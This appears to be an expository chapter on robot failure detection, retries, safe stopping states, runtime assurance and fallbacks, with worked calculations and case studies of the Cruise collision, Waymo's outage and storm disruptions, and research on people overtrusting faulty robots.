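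The right signal also depends on how the robot's model generates movement. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, compared three fairly small models in simulation. How often the joints reversed direction was the best measure for all three (AUROC 0.93, 0.79 and 0.91). Jerky motion was a good sign of failure in a model that assembles movements from a fixed set of pieces (AUROC 0.88), but useless in a diffusion model on the same task (AUROC 0.41), because diffusion smooths the path even when the robot is doing the wrong thing.

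Gupta also counted how often each model exceeded a speed limit, a common check in robot software. This count scored between 0.41 and 0.69, so it was a weak predictor of task failure. Designers still need speed limits to protect people, but they should not rely on them to detect a missed grasp. Gupta calculated each measure over a whole run, so the results do not show how early a count of reversals could warn of a failure.

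### Most alarms may be false

Suppose the cup-fetching robot runs 1,000 errands and fails at 2% of them. Its monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errand fails | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Errand succeeds | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are true. At 20 errands a day, the household would get about one false alarm a day and a true one roughly every three days. The monitor is still informative, because an errand that triggers an alarm is about 125 times as likely to fail as one that doesn't.

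The same monitor would look much better in a typical experiment. If half of the 1,000 runs failed, it would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be true. Researchers often test on this even mix because failures are otherwise scarce. As a robot fails less often, a larger share of the alarms are false. When 2% of errands fail, at least half of the alarms will be true only if the monitor flags no more than 1.8% of the successful errands.

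The 90% in this example is generous. With the progress probe's simulated results, the robot would raise 13 true alarms and the same 49 false ones, and only 4 of the true alarms would come in the first half of the run.

The 5% false-alarm rate also has to apply to the whole errand, rather than to each check. If a monitor checked the robot once a second and had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would flag about a third of successful 40-second errands. Römer and colleagues found that judging each moment separately flagged most successful runs, while adding up the scores over a short period greatly reduced false alarms.

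### Early or late alarms

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings and catches more failures, but it causes more false alarms. Römer and colleagues tested several ways of triggering FIPER, and the results for three of them show how much false alarms can increase. The last column applies their rates to 1,000 errands with 20 failures.

| Rule for the alarm | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm | Alarms in 1,000 errands |
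|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, high thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time limit | 14 true, 157 false |
| Both signals, lower thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% | 18 true, 343 false |
| Either signal | 93% | 57% | 20% | 19 true, 559 false |

Römer and colleagues deliberately changed the objects or their positions in many of these runs, so a robot in a familiar kitchen would probably raise fewer false alarms. They suggest accepting an alarm from either signal when a failure could endanger people. But if every alarm stopped the robot, this rule would interrupt more than half of all errands.

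Whether a lower alarm threshold is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a failure causes. Landeg and Tambe trained a failure detector for π0.5 that caught 80% of failures in simulation and wrongly flagged 2.0% of successes. At a lower threshold, it caught 96% and wrongly flagged 6.1%. Over 1,000 errands with 20 failures, the lower threshold would catch about 3 more failures and raise about 40 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes 20 seconds of the user's time, the extra ones take about 13 minutes. That is worthwhile if each missed failure means ten minutes of mopping, but not if it only means sending the robot back for the cup, which takes two minutes.

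Average warning time is a poor measure of whether warnings come before the damage. An alarm 30% of the way through a run is early if the robot is carrying the wrong cup, but too late to help if the robot has already dropped the cup. Designers therefore have to measure the time between the alarm and the harm for each kind of failure, and compare it with the time the robot needs to react.

### Backtracking and trying again

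A robot that detects a missed grasp can often try again. Landeg and Tambe's method, Backtrack, lets a robot do this without retraining its model. A small added network estimates from the model's internal activity how likely the run is to fail. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a controller pauses the model, moves the arm back along its recent path, and lets the model continue. The controller retraces the arm's actual movements instead of reversing the model's commands, because if a table edge had blocked the arm, reversing the command would undo a movement that never happened.

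They tested three models on ten long tasks in simulation. Each model had 2,500 runs both with and without backtracking, all with the same time limit.

| Model | Success without backtracking | With backtracking | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

The figure for π0.5 is probably too high because the researchers chose the settings using some of the runs used to calculate it. On the remaining runs, its success rate rose by 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6. On three sets of shorter tasks, where the models already did well, most gains were small and a few results were slightly worse.

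A retry can also ruin an errand that was going well. If $F$ and $S$ are the shares of runs that would fail and succeed without it, $c$ is the share of those failures that it rescues, and $b$ is the share of those successes that it ruins, the success rate changes by

$cF - bS$

If retrying rescues half of the 18 failures that set off the cup-fetching robot's alarm, it saves 9 errands, so it is worthwhile only if it ruins fewer than 9 of the 49 errands that had false alarms. With one combination of a low threshold and long retreats, backtracking lowered π0.5's success rate by 1.9 points, possibly because the retreats took too much time.

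An accurate alarm is therefore not enough to justify a retry. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes repeatedly returning the robot to the same situation and comparing the cost of completing the task after each possible response. In a home, that cost would have to include any harm to people.

### When trying again adds danger

Backtracking returns the arm to an earlier position but does not undo a spill or other change to the room. If the robot tips the cup and spills half the water, retracing its path would swing a dripping cup back over the user, and a second attempt would take its wheels across a wet floor. The robot should level the cup, stay off the wet area and call someone.

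After any unplanned contact with a person, a robot should not retry its task until someone has checked what happened. The robot failed to avoid the person the first time, and unless something has changed, a second attempt will send the arm to the same place with the same blind spot. Even pulling the arm back can injure someone if a sleeve has caught on the gripper.

The way back may also no longer be clear. *Rewind-IL* (2026) describes a robot that returns directly to an earlier position, which was safe in its tests because nothing was in the way. For cluttered spaces, it suggests retracing the path or using a motion planner. Retracing avoids furniture, but a child can put a hand where the arm was three seconds ago, so the distance and force limits must still apply during the retreat.

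The gripper needs its own rule for when the robot reverses its motion. In Landeg and Tambe's main tests, the gripper reopened when the robot retraced its path past the point where it had grasped an object. That does little harm over a table, but if the robot has just taken a cup from someone's hand and the hand has moved away, the cup falls.

The cup-fetching robot should probably retry automatically only when its gripper is empty and nobody is within the arm's reach. One retry may be enough, since Landeg and Tambe found no clear difference in success when they allowed π0.5 between one and five retreats per run.

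## Choosing what the robot does when it cannot carry on

When a retry has failed, or someone is too close for the robot to attempt one, the robot needs another way to end the errand. Designers can choose one by going through the errand stage by stage and asking what would happen if the robot stayed exactly as it was for an hour. This is better than only writing "stop" in the specification.

| Moment in the errand | If the robot simply freezes | Safer state |
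|---|---|---|
| Crossing the living room | Someone trips over it after dark | Beside the wall, cup level, a light on |
| In the kitchen doorway | A wheelchair user cannot get through | Clear of the doorway, then beside the wall |
| Handing over the cup, with the user's fingers around it | The user tugs against a locked gripper and spills the water | Grip released once the user bears the weight, arm still |
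| Arm pressing a hand against the table | The hand stays trapped | Arm loose enough for the person to push it away |

The last row conflicts with the usual factory design, in which brakes clamp the joints as soon as the power goes off. The brakes stop a heavy arm from dropping on someone, but they also hold a trapped hand in place. An arm that works within reach of people therefore needs a brake release that a bystander can find, or joints light enough to push by hand.

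A state can also stop being safe while the robot waits. If the cup-fetching robot uses 40 watts when idle and has 20 watt-hours left, its battery lasts half an hour. If its gripper needs power to hold the cup, the robot has to put the cup down before then.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power.

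| Category | Power to the motors | Wheeled robot carrying a cup | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Brakes lock, water may spill | Collapses or topples |
| 1 | On until the robot has stopped, then off | Slows smoothly, then brakes hold it | Can sit down before the power goes off |
| 2 | Stays on after the stop | Keeps the cup level | Stands and keeps balancing |

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, permits stop categories 0 and 1 but not category 2, presumably because category 2 leaves the motors powered and the machine could start moving again. The rule makes little difference to a robot on wheels, but a humanoid has to end an emergency stop in a posture it can hold without power, which usually rules out standing.

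Locking a humanoid's joints does not solve the problem if it is in the middle of a step. Its centre of mass may then be beyond the edge of the foot on the ground, and it tips like a pole balanced on one end. If the centre of mass is at height $l$ and starts a distance $x_0$ beyond the edge, then for small angles

$x(t) = x_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a height of 0.7 metres and a starting distance of 2 centimetres, the robot's centre of mass is about 7 centimetres out after half a second and 42 centimetres out after a second. A walking robot already has some forward speed, so it would fall sooner. Its controller has only a few tenths of a second to place the other foot, and it needs power to do so.

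### How Digit came to sit down

A safety device can cause a robot to fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company added an external safety controller to an earlier version of Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. If communication with the robot failed, the robot fell over. Cutting power when a signal is lost makes sense for a machine bolted to the floor, but for this robot, losing the signal created a new hazard.

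Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, published by heise, explains that during this stop the motors keep their power until Digit can stop gently without falling. Agility still kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers, because a controlled stop did not make Digit safe to stand next to.

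Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without those barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Agility's announcement, which describes the robot as watching for people and "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Moving aside lets the robot carry on working. Stopping interrupts the work, and the robot still needs its motors to balance. Sitting takes longest to recover from, but a seated robot has a low centre of mass and a much shorter distance to fall.

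The company calls this *cooperative safety*, meaning people and robots share a space but keep a safe distance. The term does not cover close contact, such as Digit 5 handing someone a cup. Legged humanoids also remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). A buyer should ask how far away Digit 5 can detect a person and how long it takes to sit, since those figures determine how much room it needs. The buyer should also ask what it does with a 50-pound (23-kilogram) load, its maximum, when it has to sit.

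Agility also plans safeguards outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld device that lets a manager stop a robot, and systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors. The systems could help when a person is about to come round a corner. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so there is no record yet of how it behaves among workers.

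The number of robots matters as well. According to heise, the safety functions in an earlier Digit's controller met *performance level d*, which allows between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in a million. A dangerous failure means that a safety function, such as the stop, would not work if someone needed it; it does not necessarily injure anyone. If 500 robots each worked 16 hours a day for 300 days a year, they would run for 2.4 million hours a year and, at this level, have between one dangerous failure every four years and about two and a half a year.

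Agility's robots have logged a little over 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if dangerous failures occurred at ten times the maximum permitted rate, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing none in that time, so the company has to support its claim mainly by analysing the design. The performance level applies to the controller and does not measure how often the AI that detects people misses one.

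### Losing functions in a planned order

Most faults do not require the robot to stop everything. For each fault, designers can write down what triggers the degraded mode, what the robot may no longer do, what it must still be able to do, and how it returns to normal. For the cup-fetching robot, the table might look like this:

| Trigger | Function lost | Function kept | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
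| Wi-Fi drops out | New spoken requests | Current errand, obstacle detection | Automatic after 30 seconds of steady connection |
| Battery falls to 20% | New errands | Current errand, driving to the charger | Automatic at 50% |
| Camera is smeared | Carrying and handing over | Slow driving to the wall, using the laser scanner | Someone wipes the lens and the camera passes a test |
| Gripper's force sensor fails | Grasping and handovers | Driving, and holding a cup until someone takes it | Technician repairs it |
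| No distance reading for 0.1 seconds | Driving | Holding the cup level, sounding a warning | User checks the scanner and confirms the restart |
| Unplanned contact with a person | All movement that the robot starts itself | Holding the cup level, yielding when pushed | Someone checks the person, then restarts the robot |

A robot should have to meet stricter conditions to resume normal operation than to leave it. If it stopped accepting errands at 20% charge and started again at 21%, it would keep switching back and forth. After a fault that could have hurt someone, the robot needs a person's approval to restart, since an intermittent sensor often works again for a few seconds before failing.

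Faults can also coincide, and the table's six triggers make 15 pairs. A simple rule is that the robot keeps only the functions that every active row allows. If the battery is low and the scanner then fails, the robot is no longer allowed to drive, so it cannot reach the charger. Someone has to push it there, or its battery will run out in the middle of the room. Designers can find such cases by checking the pairs in advance and, for example, add a lever that frees the wheels so that the robot can be pushed.

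### Handing control to something simpler

A degraded mode is useful only if the robot reliably enters it in time. The switch cannot depend on the learned controller, because that may be the part that has failed. *Runtime assurance* means supervising a complicated controller while it runs and overriding it when necessary. The best-known design is *Simplex*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

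Simplex has three parts. An advanced controller, here the neural network, normally drives the robot. A simple backup controller can do very little, perhaps only brake in a straight line while holding the cup level, but engineers can analyse it completely. A switch hands control to the backup before it is too late for the backup to reach a safe state. Engineers then have to prove that the switch acts in time and that the backup works from wherever it takes over, but they don't have to prove that the neural network is safe.

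Suppose the robot is driving towards a chair at speed $v$. The backup needs a time $\tau$ to react and then slows at a constant rate $a$, so the switch must act while the distance to the chair satisfies

$d \ge v\tau + \dfrac{v^2}{2a}$

At 1.0 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.25 metres while braking. The switch therefore has to act at least 0.35 metres from the chair. The robot brakes more gently here than in the earlier separation example, to keep the water in the cup. The distance needed falls to 0.11 metres at 0.5 metres per second and rises to 0.71 metres at 1.5 metres per second.

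In practice the switch has to act sooner. If it checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 metres between checks, so the switch should act at 0.45 metres instead of 0.35. If a visitor is walking towards the robot, the separation formula adds the 0.96 metres she covers while the robot stops to the original 0.35 metres, which makes 1.31 metres before any margins.

The proof also depends on its assumptions. On a wet floor the robot might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and would need 0.60 metres to stop. If it still switched at 0.35 metres, it would hit the chair at about 0.7 metres per second, even though the backup controller had worked as designed. The designers have to assume the weakest braking possible within the operating envelope, or have the robot measure its grip as it drives.

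Simplex suits a wheeled robot better than a humanoid. Braking a wheeled base is simple, but a humanoid's backup controller has to keep the robot balanced while it finishes a step and sits down. A controller that can do this from any point in a stride is itself complicated, and much harder to analyse than a brake.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to the backup ends the errand, at least for a moment. A *safety filter* intervenes more gently by changing the network's command only as much as necessary. One common kind uses a *control barrier function*, $h$, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter picks the command $u$ that is closest to the network's command $u_{\text{net}}$ and keeps $h$ from falling too fast:

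$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{net}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. The allowed speed of approach falls as the robot nears the edge.

Suppose the robot must stay 0.4 metres from a visitor who is standing still, so $h = d - 0.4$, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. When the robot is heading straight for her, the condition limits its speed to $d - 0.4$ metres per second. It may drive at up to 0.8 metres per second at a distance of 1.2 metres, and at up to 0.2 at 0.6 metres. At 1.2 metres, the filter would therefore reduce a command of 1.0 metre per second from the network to 0.8, but leave a command of 0.5 unchanged.

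If the visitor walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the same condition requires the robot to reverse at 0.8 metres per second when the visitor is 1.2 metres away. If a toddler is standing behind the robot, no command satisfies the limits for both people. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the filter does when no command satisfies every limit, and stopping with the arm folded in may be the least bad choice.

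Filters also cover only the hazards written into $h$, so a filter for distance won't stop a cup from tipping. A filter can also make the robot harder to predict, because bystanders see the corrected movement but not the reason for it. If the network keeps outputting unsafe speeds, the problem may go unnoticed for months because the filter corrects them, so engineers should record how often the filter changes the network's commands and by how much.

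Neither Simplex nor a safety filter protects people the sensors miss. Both calculate $d$ from the robot's model of its surroundings, so if that model omits a person, a trusted controller can injure them.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to roughly 7 miles (11 kilometres) an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

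The car's fallback was to pull over. Driverless-car engineers call the end of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*, which corresponds to a safe state. After a light knock on the side, it usually makes sense to clear the road, because a car that stays in its lane may cause a second crash.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out what had gone wrong. Exponent concluded that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software also failed to recognise that the woman was under the car, although a side camera had her legs in view. Cruise's engineers had intended the car to clear the lane after a side impact if nobody was in the way. The car had already stopped, which was much safer, but these errors led the fallback to move it again.

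Better classification would have helped, but the rule for choosing a fallback also relied too much on what the car detected. When a car has just hit something, "no person detected" is weak evidence that nobody is there, because its sensors cover the space under the car least well. If the sensors were tracking someone just before the impact and then lost them, that person is most likely against the car or under it.

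Designers can decide whether a car should pull over after a crash by comparing the harm of moving it with the harm of leaving it where it is. Suppose they count dragging a person as 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for ten minutes. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. Few sensing systems could justify that much confidence seconds after a crash. The car should therefore stay put until someone has looked underneath, unless it is on a railway crossing, where it might have to accept a higher risk.

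In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash. The same reasoning applies to the cup-fetching robot. If its base bumps into something it cannot identify, it should not drive to its usual place by the wall until someone has checked the floor around it.

### When everyone calls for help at once

Asking a person before moving might have prevented the dragging. Most driverless-car companies have remote staff for situations that their cars cannot resolve, and a home robot company could do the same. This is a good fallback for isolated problems, but there can be too few staff to help when many robots have the same problem at once.

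Suppose a company has 1,000 robots and 20 remote staff, and each call takes a minute. The staff can handle 1,200 calls an hour.

| | Ordinary hour | Citywide emergency |
|---|---|---|
| How often each working robot asks | Every 2 hours | Every 10 minutes |
| Calls an hour if nobody has to wait | 500 | 6,000 |
| Calls that staff can handle | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Typical wait | Almost none | About 40 minutes |

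In an ordinary hour the staff are busy 42% of the time, and the service looks generously staffed. In the emergency, the queue grows until about 800 robots are standing still. The 200 that are still working then make 1,200 calls an hour, exactly what the staff can handle. With $N$ robots, staff who handle $\mu$ calls a minute, and $Z$ minutes of work between calls, the average time that a robot spends waiting and being helped is

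$W = \dfrac{N}{\mu} - Z = \dfrac{1000}{20} - 10 = 40 \text{ minutes}$

The queue also grows quickly. About half of the robots would be standing still within ten minutes, so a manager who takes an hour to decide what to do would be far too late.

The company could hire 100 staff, who would have little to do on most days. It could keep no more than 200 robots in any area that one emergency could affect. Or it could give the robots a fallback they can carry out alone, so that they need help a fifth as often in an emergency.

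Outsiders cannot do this calculation for real fleets. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. However, Waymo does disclose its staffing in *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 50 robots in the example.

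Waymo's agents answer questions from the car and give advice that its software can reject, but they do not drive. The senator's office worries about the connection delay, which has a median of 0.15 seconds each way for American centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. That delay could matter if a moving car relied on the advice, but for a car waiting at a junction, the queue for an agent matters far more.

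Human advice can also be wrong. The report cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A robot should therefore stay within its own limits when it receives advice, just as it would when its user makes a request.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described what happened to its cars in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until they get an answer.

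Waymo's software detected dark traffic signals from about noon, and the cars handled them for some hours. From about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation far exceeded the usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, an average of about two per car. Some news reports and officials wrongly described these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic.

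More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The stops may still have done a lot of harm, because the 96% would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving off. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The agency also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

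Waymo's help line for emergency services failed in the same way as its help for the cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. City staff called the line 31 times, according to testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco, and the mayor eventually got through by contacting Waymo's executives. A California law now requires companies to connect emergency services with a person within 30 seconds.

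Most of the cars' driving seems to have worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because engineers had programmed the cars to wait for confirmation, and whether that was a sensible fallback depended on how many other cars were waiting. Waymo explains that it introduced the confirmations early on, out of caution, and is now adapting them to its current scale.

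In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether waiting in a traffic lane should count as a fallback. He argues that a car waiting for help should keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, because it depends on a person to resolve the problem.

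Smith also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. When that happens, answering calls in the order they arrive wastes time, because a car near the back of a jam cannot move even after remote staff have helped it. The staff would need to see the whole jam and free the front car first.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that its cars ask for fewer confirmations there. Marking the area reduces the requests that cause the queue, which seems more valuable than adding staff. However, the confirmations presumably caught some mistakes, so the cars now have to be right more often on their own.

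Waymo's staff might also have suspended the service earlier. They told the city that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new passengers while existing trips continued. In the worked example, a fleet can go from coping to having half its cars stationary in ten minutes, so the decision has to be based on a limit that staff agreed beforehand, such as a maximum queue length.

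### The Fourth of July

After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge. In a statement quoted in ABC7's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" for disrupting "several" of its cars. It also told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed and that its roadside crews had worked quickly to clear the cars.

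The city's account is harsher. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor wrote that Waymo cars had struggled even before the fireworks began, and that by the end of the show they were stuck in traffic lanes and had trapped public shuttle buses. Human drivers were also stuck for hours, so it is unclear how much of the jam Waymo's cars caused.

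Many people in the area lost mobile phone service that night. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants would be too few for 100 stuck cars anyway. He was describing a possibility, and Waymo's statements do not confirm that its cars lost contact. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December power cut had also disrupted mobile networks. An emergency can therefore leave more cars needing remote help while making it harder for them to get it.

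Waymo said some of the cars ran out of battery while they waited and had to be towed (KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*). A car waiting for help has not reached a safe state if it will later be stuck in the road without power. It should start looking for a place to park while it still has enough charge to get there.

The mayor wants companies to prove that their cars can cope with major events before deploying them. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Those successes are relevant only to events where the roads stay passable.

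### Leaving before the storm

During a flood, stopping can be the right choice and still cause harm. In spring 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio entered a flooded lane and was swept into a creek. Waymo then recalled 3,791 cars because they might keep driving after their software detected a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

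On 18 November 2026, during a storm that flooded parts of San Francisco, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from the manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes still passable (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Stopping was much better than driving into deep water, and may even have been what the recall was meant to achieve, but the car stopped in the wrong place. A human driver would probably have reversed or edged around the water.

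Several cars caused traffic jams that day (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), and Waymo announced it was suspending its Bay Area service because of the rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The smaller fleet meant fewer cars to rescue, but the pause came too late for those on the flooded streets.

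Five days later, with more heavy rain and unusually high tides on the way, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before the storm. The mayor announced the agreement on Sunday night (St. Clair, 2026, in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Keeping the cars in their depot meant they could not block Oak Street, even if they handled floods badly. The pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday and had no fixed end, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*.

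Early withdrawal works only for emergencies that someone can foresee, such as a forecast storm or scheduled fireworks. It does not help with a substation fire that starts without warning. Withdrawing early also removes the service when some people need it most, so the right trigger depends on both the risk and the loss of service, as with the alarm threshold for a retry.

### A power cut with a thousand home robots

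A power cut would affect home robots more than cars in one respect, because it would also switch off most households' Wi-Fi. If 1,000 cup-fetching robots in one city lost their connection in the same second, any fallback that starts by contacting the manufacturer would fail in every home.

Each robot must therefore be able to reach a safe state using only its own battery, sensors and safety controller. If the room is light enough, it could finish the delivery. Otherwise, it could put the cup on the nearest table it can reach safely and park by the wall. If the robot cannot drive, the household needs a way to move it without power. A resident with a walking frame may have nobody to call for help, unlike San Francisco's firefighters, who could at least call a tow truck.

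The manufacturer should also limit how many robots one event can affect. With 20 staff and the call rates in the example, it could support 1,000 robots spread evenly over five distant cities, because a power cut in one city would leave only 200 robots needing help. If all 1,000 were in one city, a power cut there would overwhelm the staff. The manufacturer should also limit how many robots receive a software update at once, since a faulty update can disable robots in all five cities on the same night.

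If the electricity company warns of a power cut, the robot can prepare. It might charge fully, put a bottle of water and the telephone within the resident's reach, and return to its dock before the power goes off.

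## Keeping people's reliance in line with what the robot can do

Even a robot with a good fallback can hurt people who rely on it for something it cannot do. People also miss out on a robot's benefits when they refuse to use it for things it does well. Calibrated reliance, which matches what the robot can do, avoids both mistakes. A 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See describes two ways besides calibration to judge whether trust is well placed.

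*Resolution* is how much a person's trust changes when the robot's ability changes. *Specificity* is how well the person adjusts that trust for each of the robot's functions and from one moment to another.

Suppose a resident asks the cup-fetching robot for a lidded cup, an open mug and a wine glass equally often.

| Errand | Robot succeeds | Resident with no resolution expects | Resident with good resolution expects |
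|---|---|---|---|
| Lidded cup | 98% | 85% | 97% |
| Open mug | 90% | 85% | 88% |
| Wine glass | 67% | 85% | 70% |
| Average | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Both residents' expectations are right on average. But the first resident is as willing to send the robot for a wine glass as for a lidded cup, and the robot fails with the glass more than twice as often as she expects.

When only part of a robot is at fault, a user should rely less on that part, and only until the fault is fixed. If the robot mishears her one morning, she might stop using it altogether, even though its hearing doesn't affect its grip. If its camera is smeared, she should rely on the camera less until someone wipes the lens, and then as much as before.

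### Following a robot that has just made mistakes

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, guide volunteers to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly, for example by leading them into the wrong room. The researchers then staged a fire by filling the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot, now lit up, pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway through which the volunteers had come in, and all 26 followed it.

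Further trials brought the total to 42 volunteers, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). People still followed the robot after an experimenter told them it had broken down. Some even followed it when it pointed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture, although others began to question it then.

The result is striking, but only about 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot err. If a fifth of people would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Smoke in the hallway may also have made the familiar way out less attractive, and only a third of the participants noticed the doorway they had used, according to Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*. Participants who hadn't noticed another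 way out were not really choosing the robot over it.

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in a calmer setting, where 40 people were invited to a friend's house for lunch. The friend was out, and a home robot met them instead. For some visitors it worked well, while for others it drove in the wrong direction and carried out the wrong commands. It then asked both groups to throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and log in to the friend's laptop with a password it gave them.

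According to Washburn and colleagues, 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice when the robot asked. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they obeyed it about as often as they obeyed the working one. Their willingness to comply depended more clearly on whether they could undo the result.

Salem and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, sorted the explanations people gave afterwards. Twenty-six said, in effect, that they were just following instructions, eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and six expressed regret. One participant assumed that somebody had programmed the robot to do the right thing. We can't tell from these answers how many people would pour juice into a real friend's plant.

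People can therefore say they trust a robot less and still obey it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 69 studies, with 7,769 participants, in which the robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. Salem's visitors also gave the faulty robot lower trust ratings, but they still did what it asked. A designer who sees low trust scores after a fault cannot assume that users will stop following the robot's advice.

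Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, argue that researchers often mistake compliance for trust. They asked people why they would comply with a robot, and the reasons included the situation and things people had seen in the media. A person who walks into a dark room out of politeness is in as much danger as one who trusts the robot. But the reason affects the remedy, because better information about the robot's reliability may do little for someone who is obeying out of habit.

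People do not always obey robots. Washburn and colleagues had a delivery robot lead students through a university library and stop at an emergency exit. It beeped and waited for a minute, but nobody opened the door. The students said they were unsure what it wanted, so this is weak evidence that they would have refused a clear request. The same experiment may help explain the staged fire, because at another stop half the participants noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view, but none did when the robot was more engaging.

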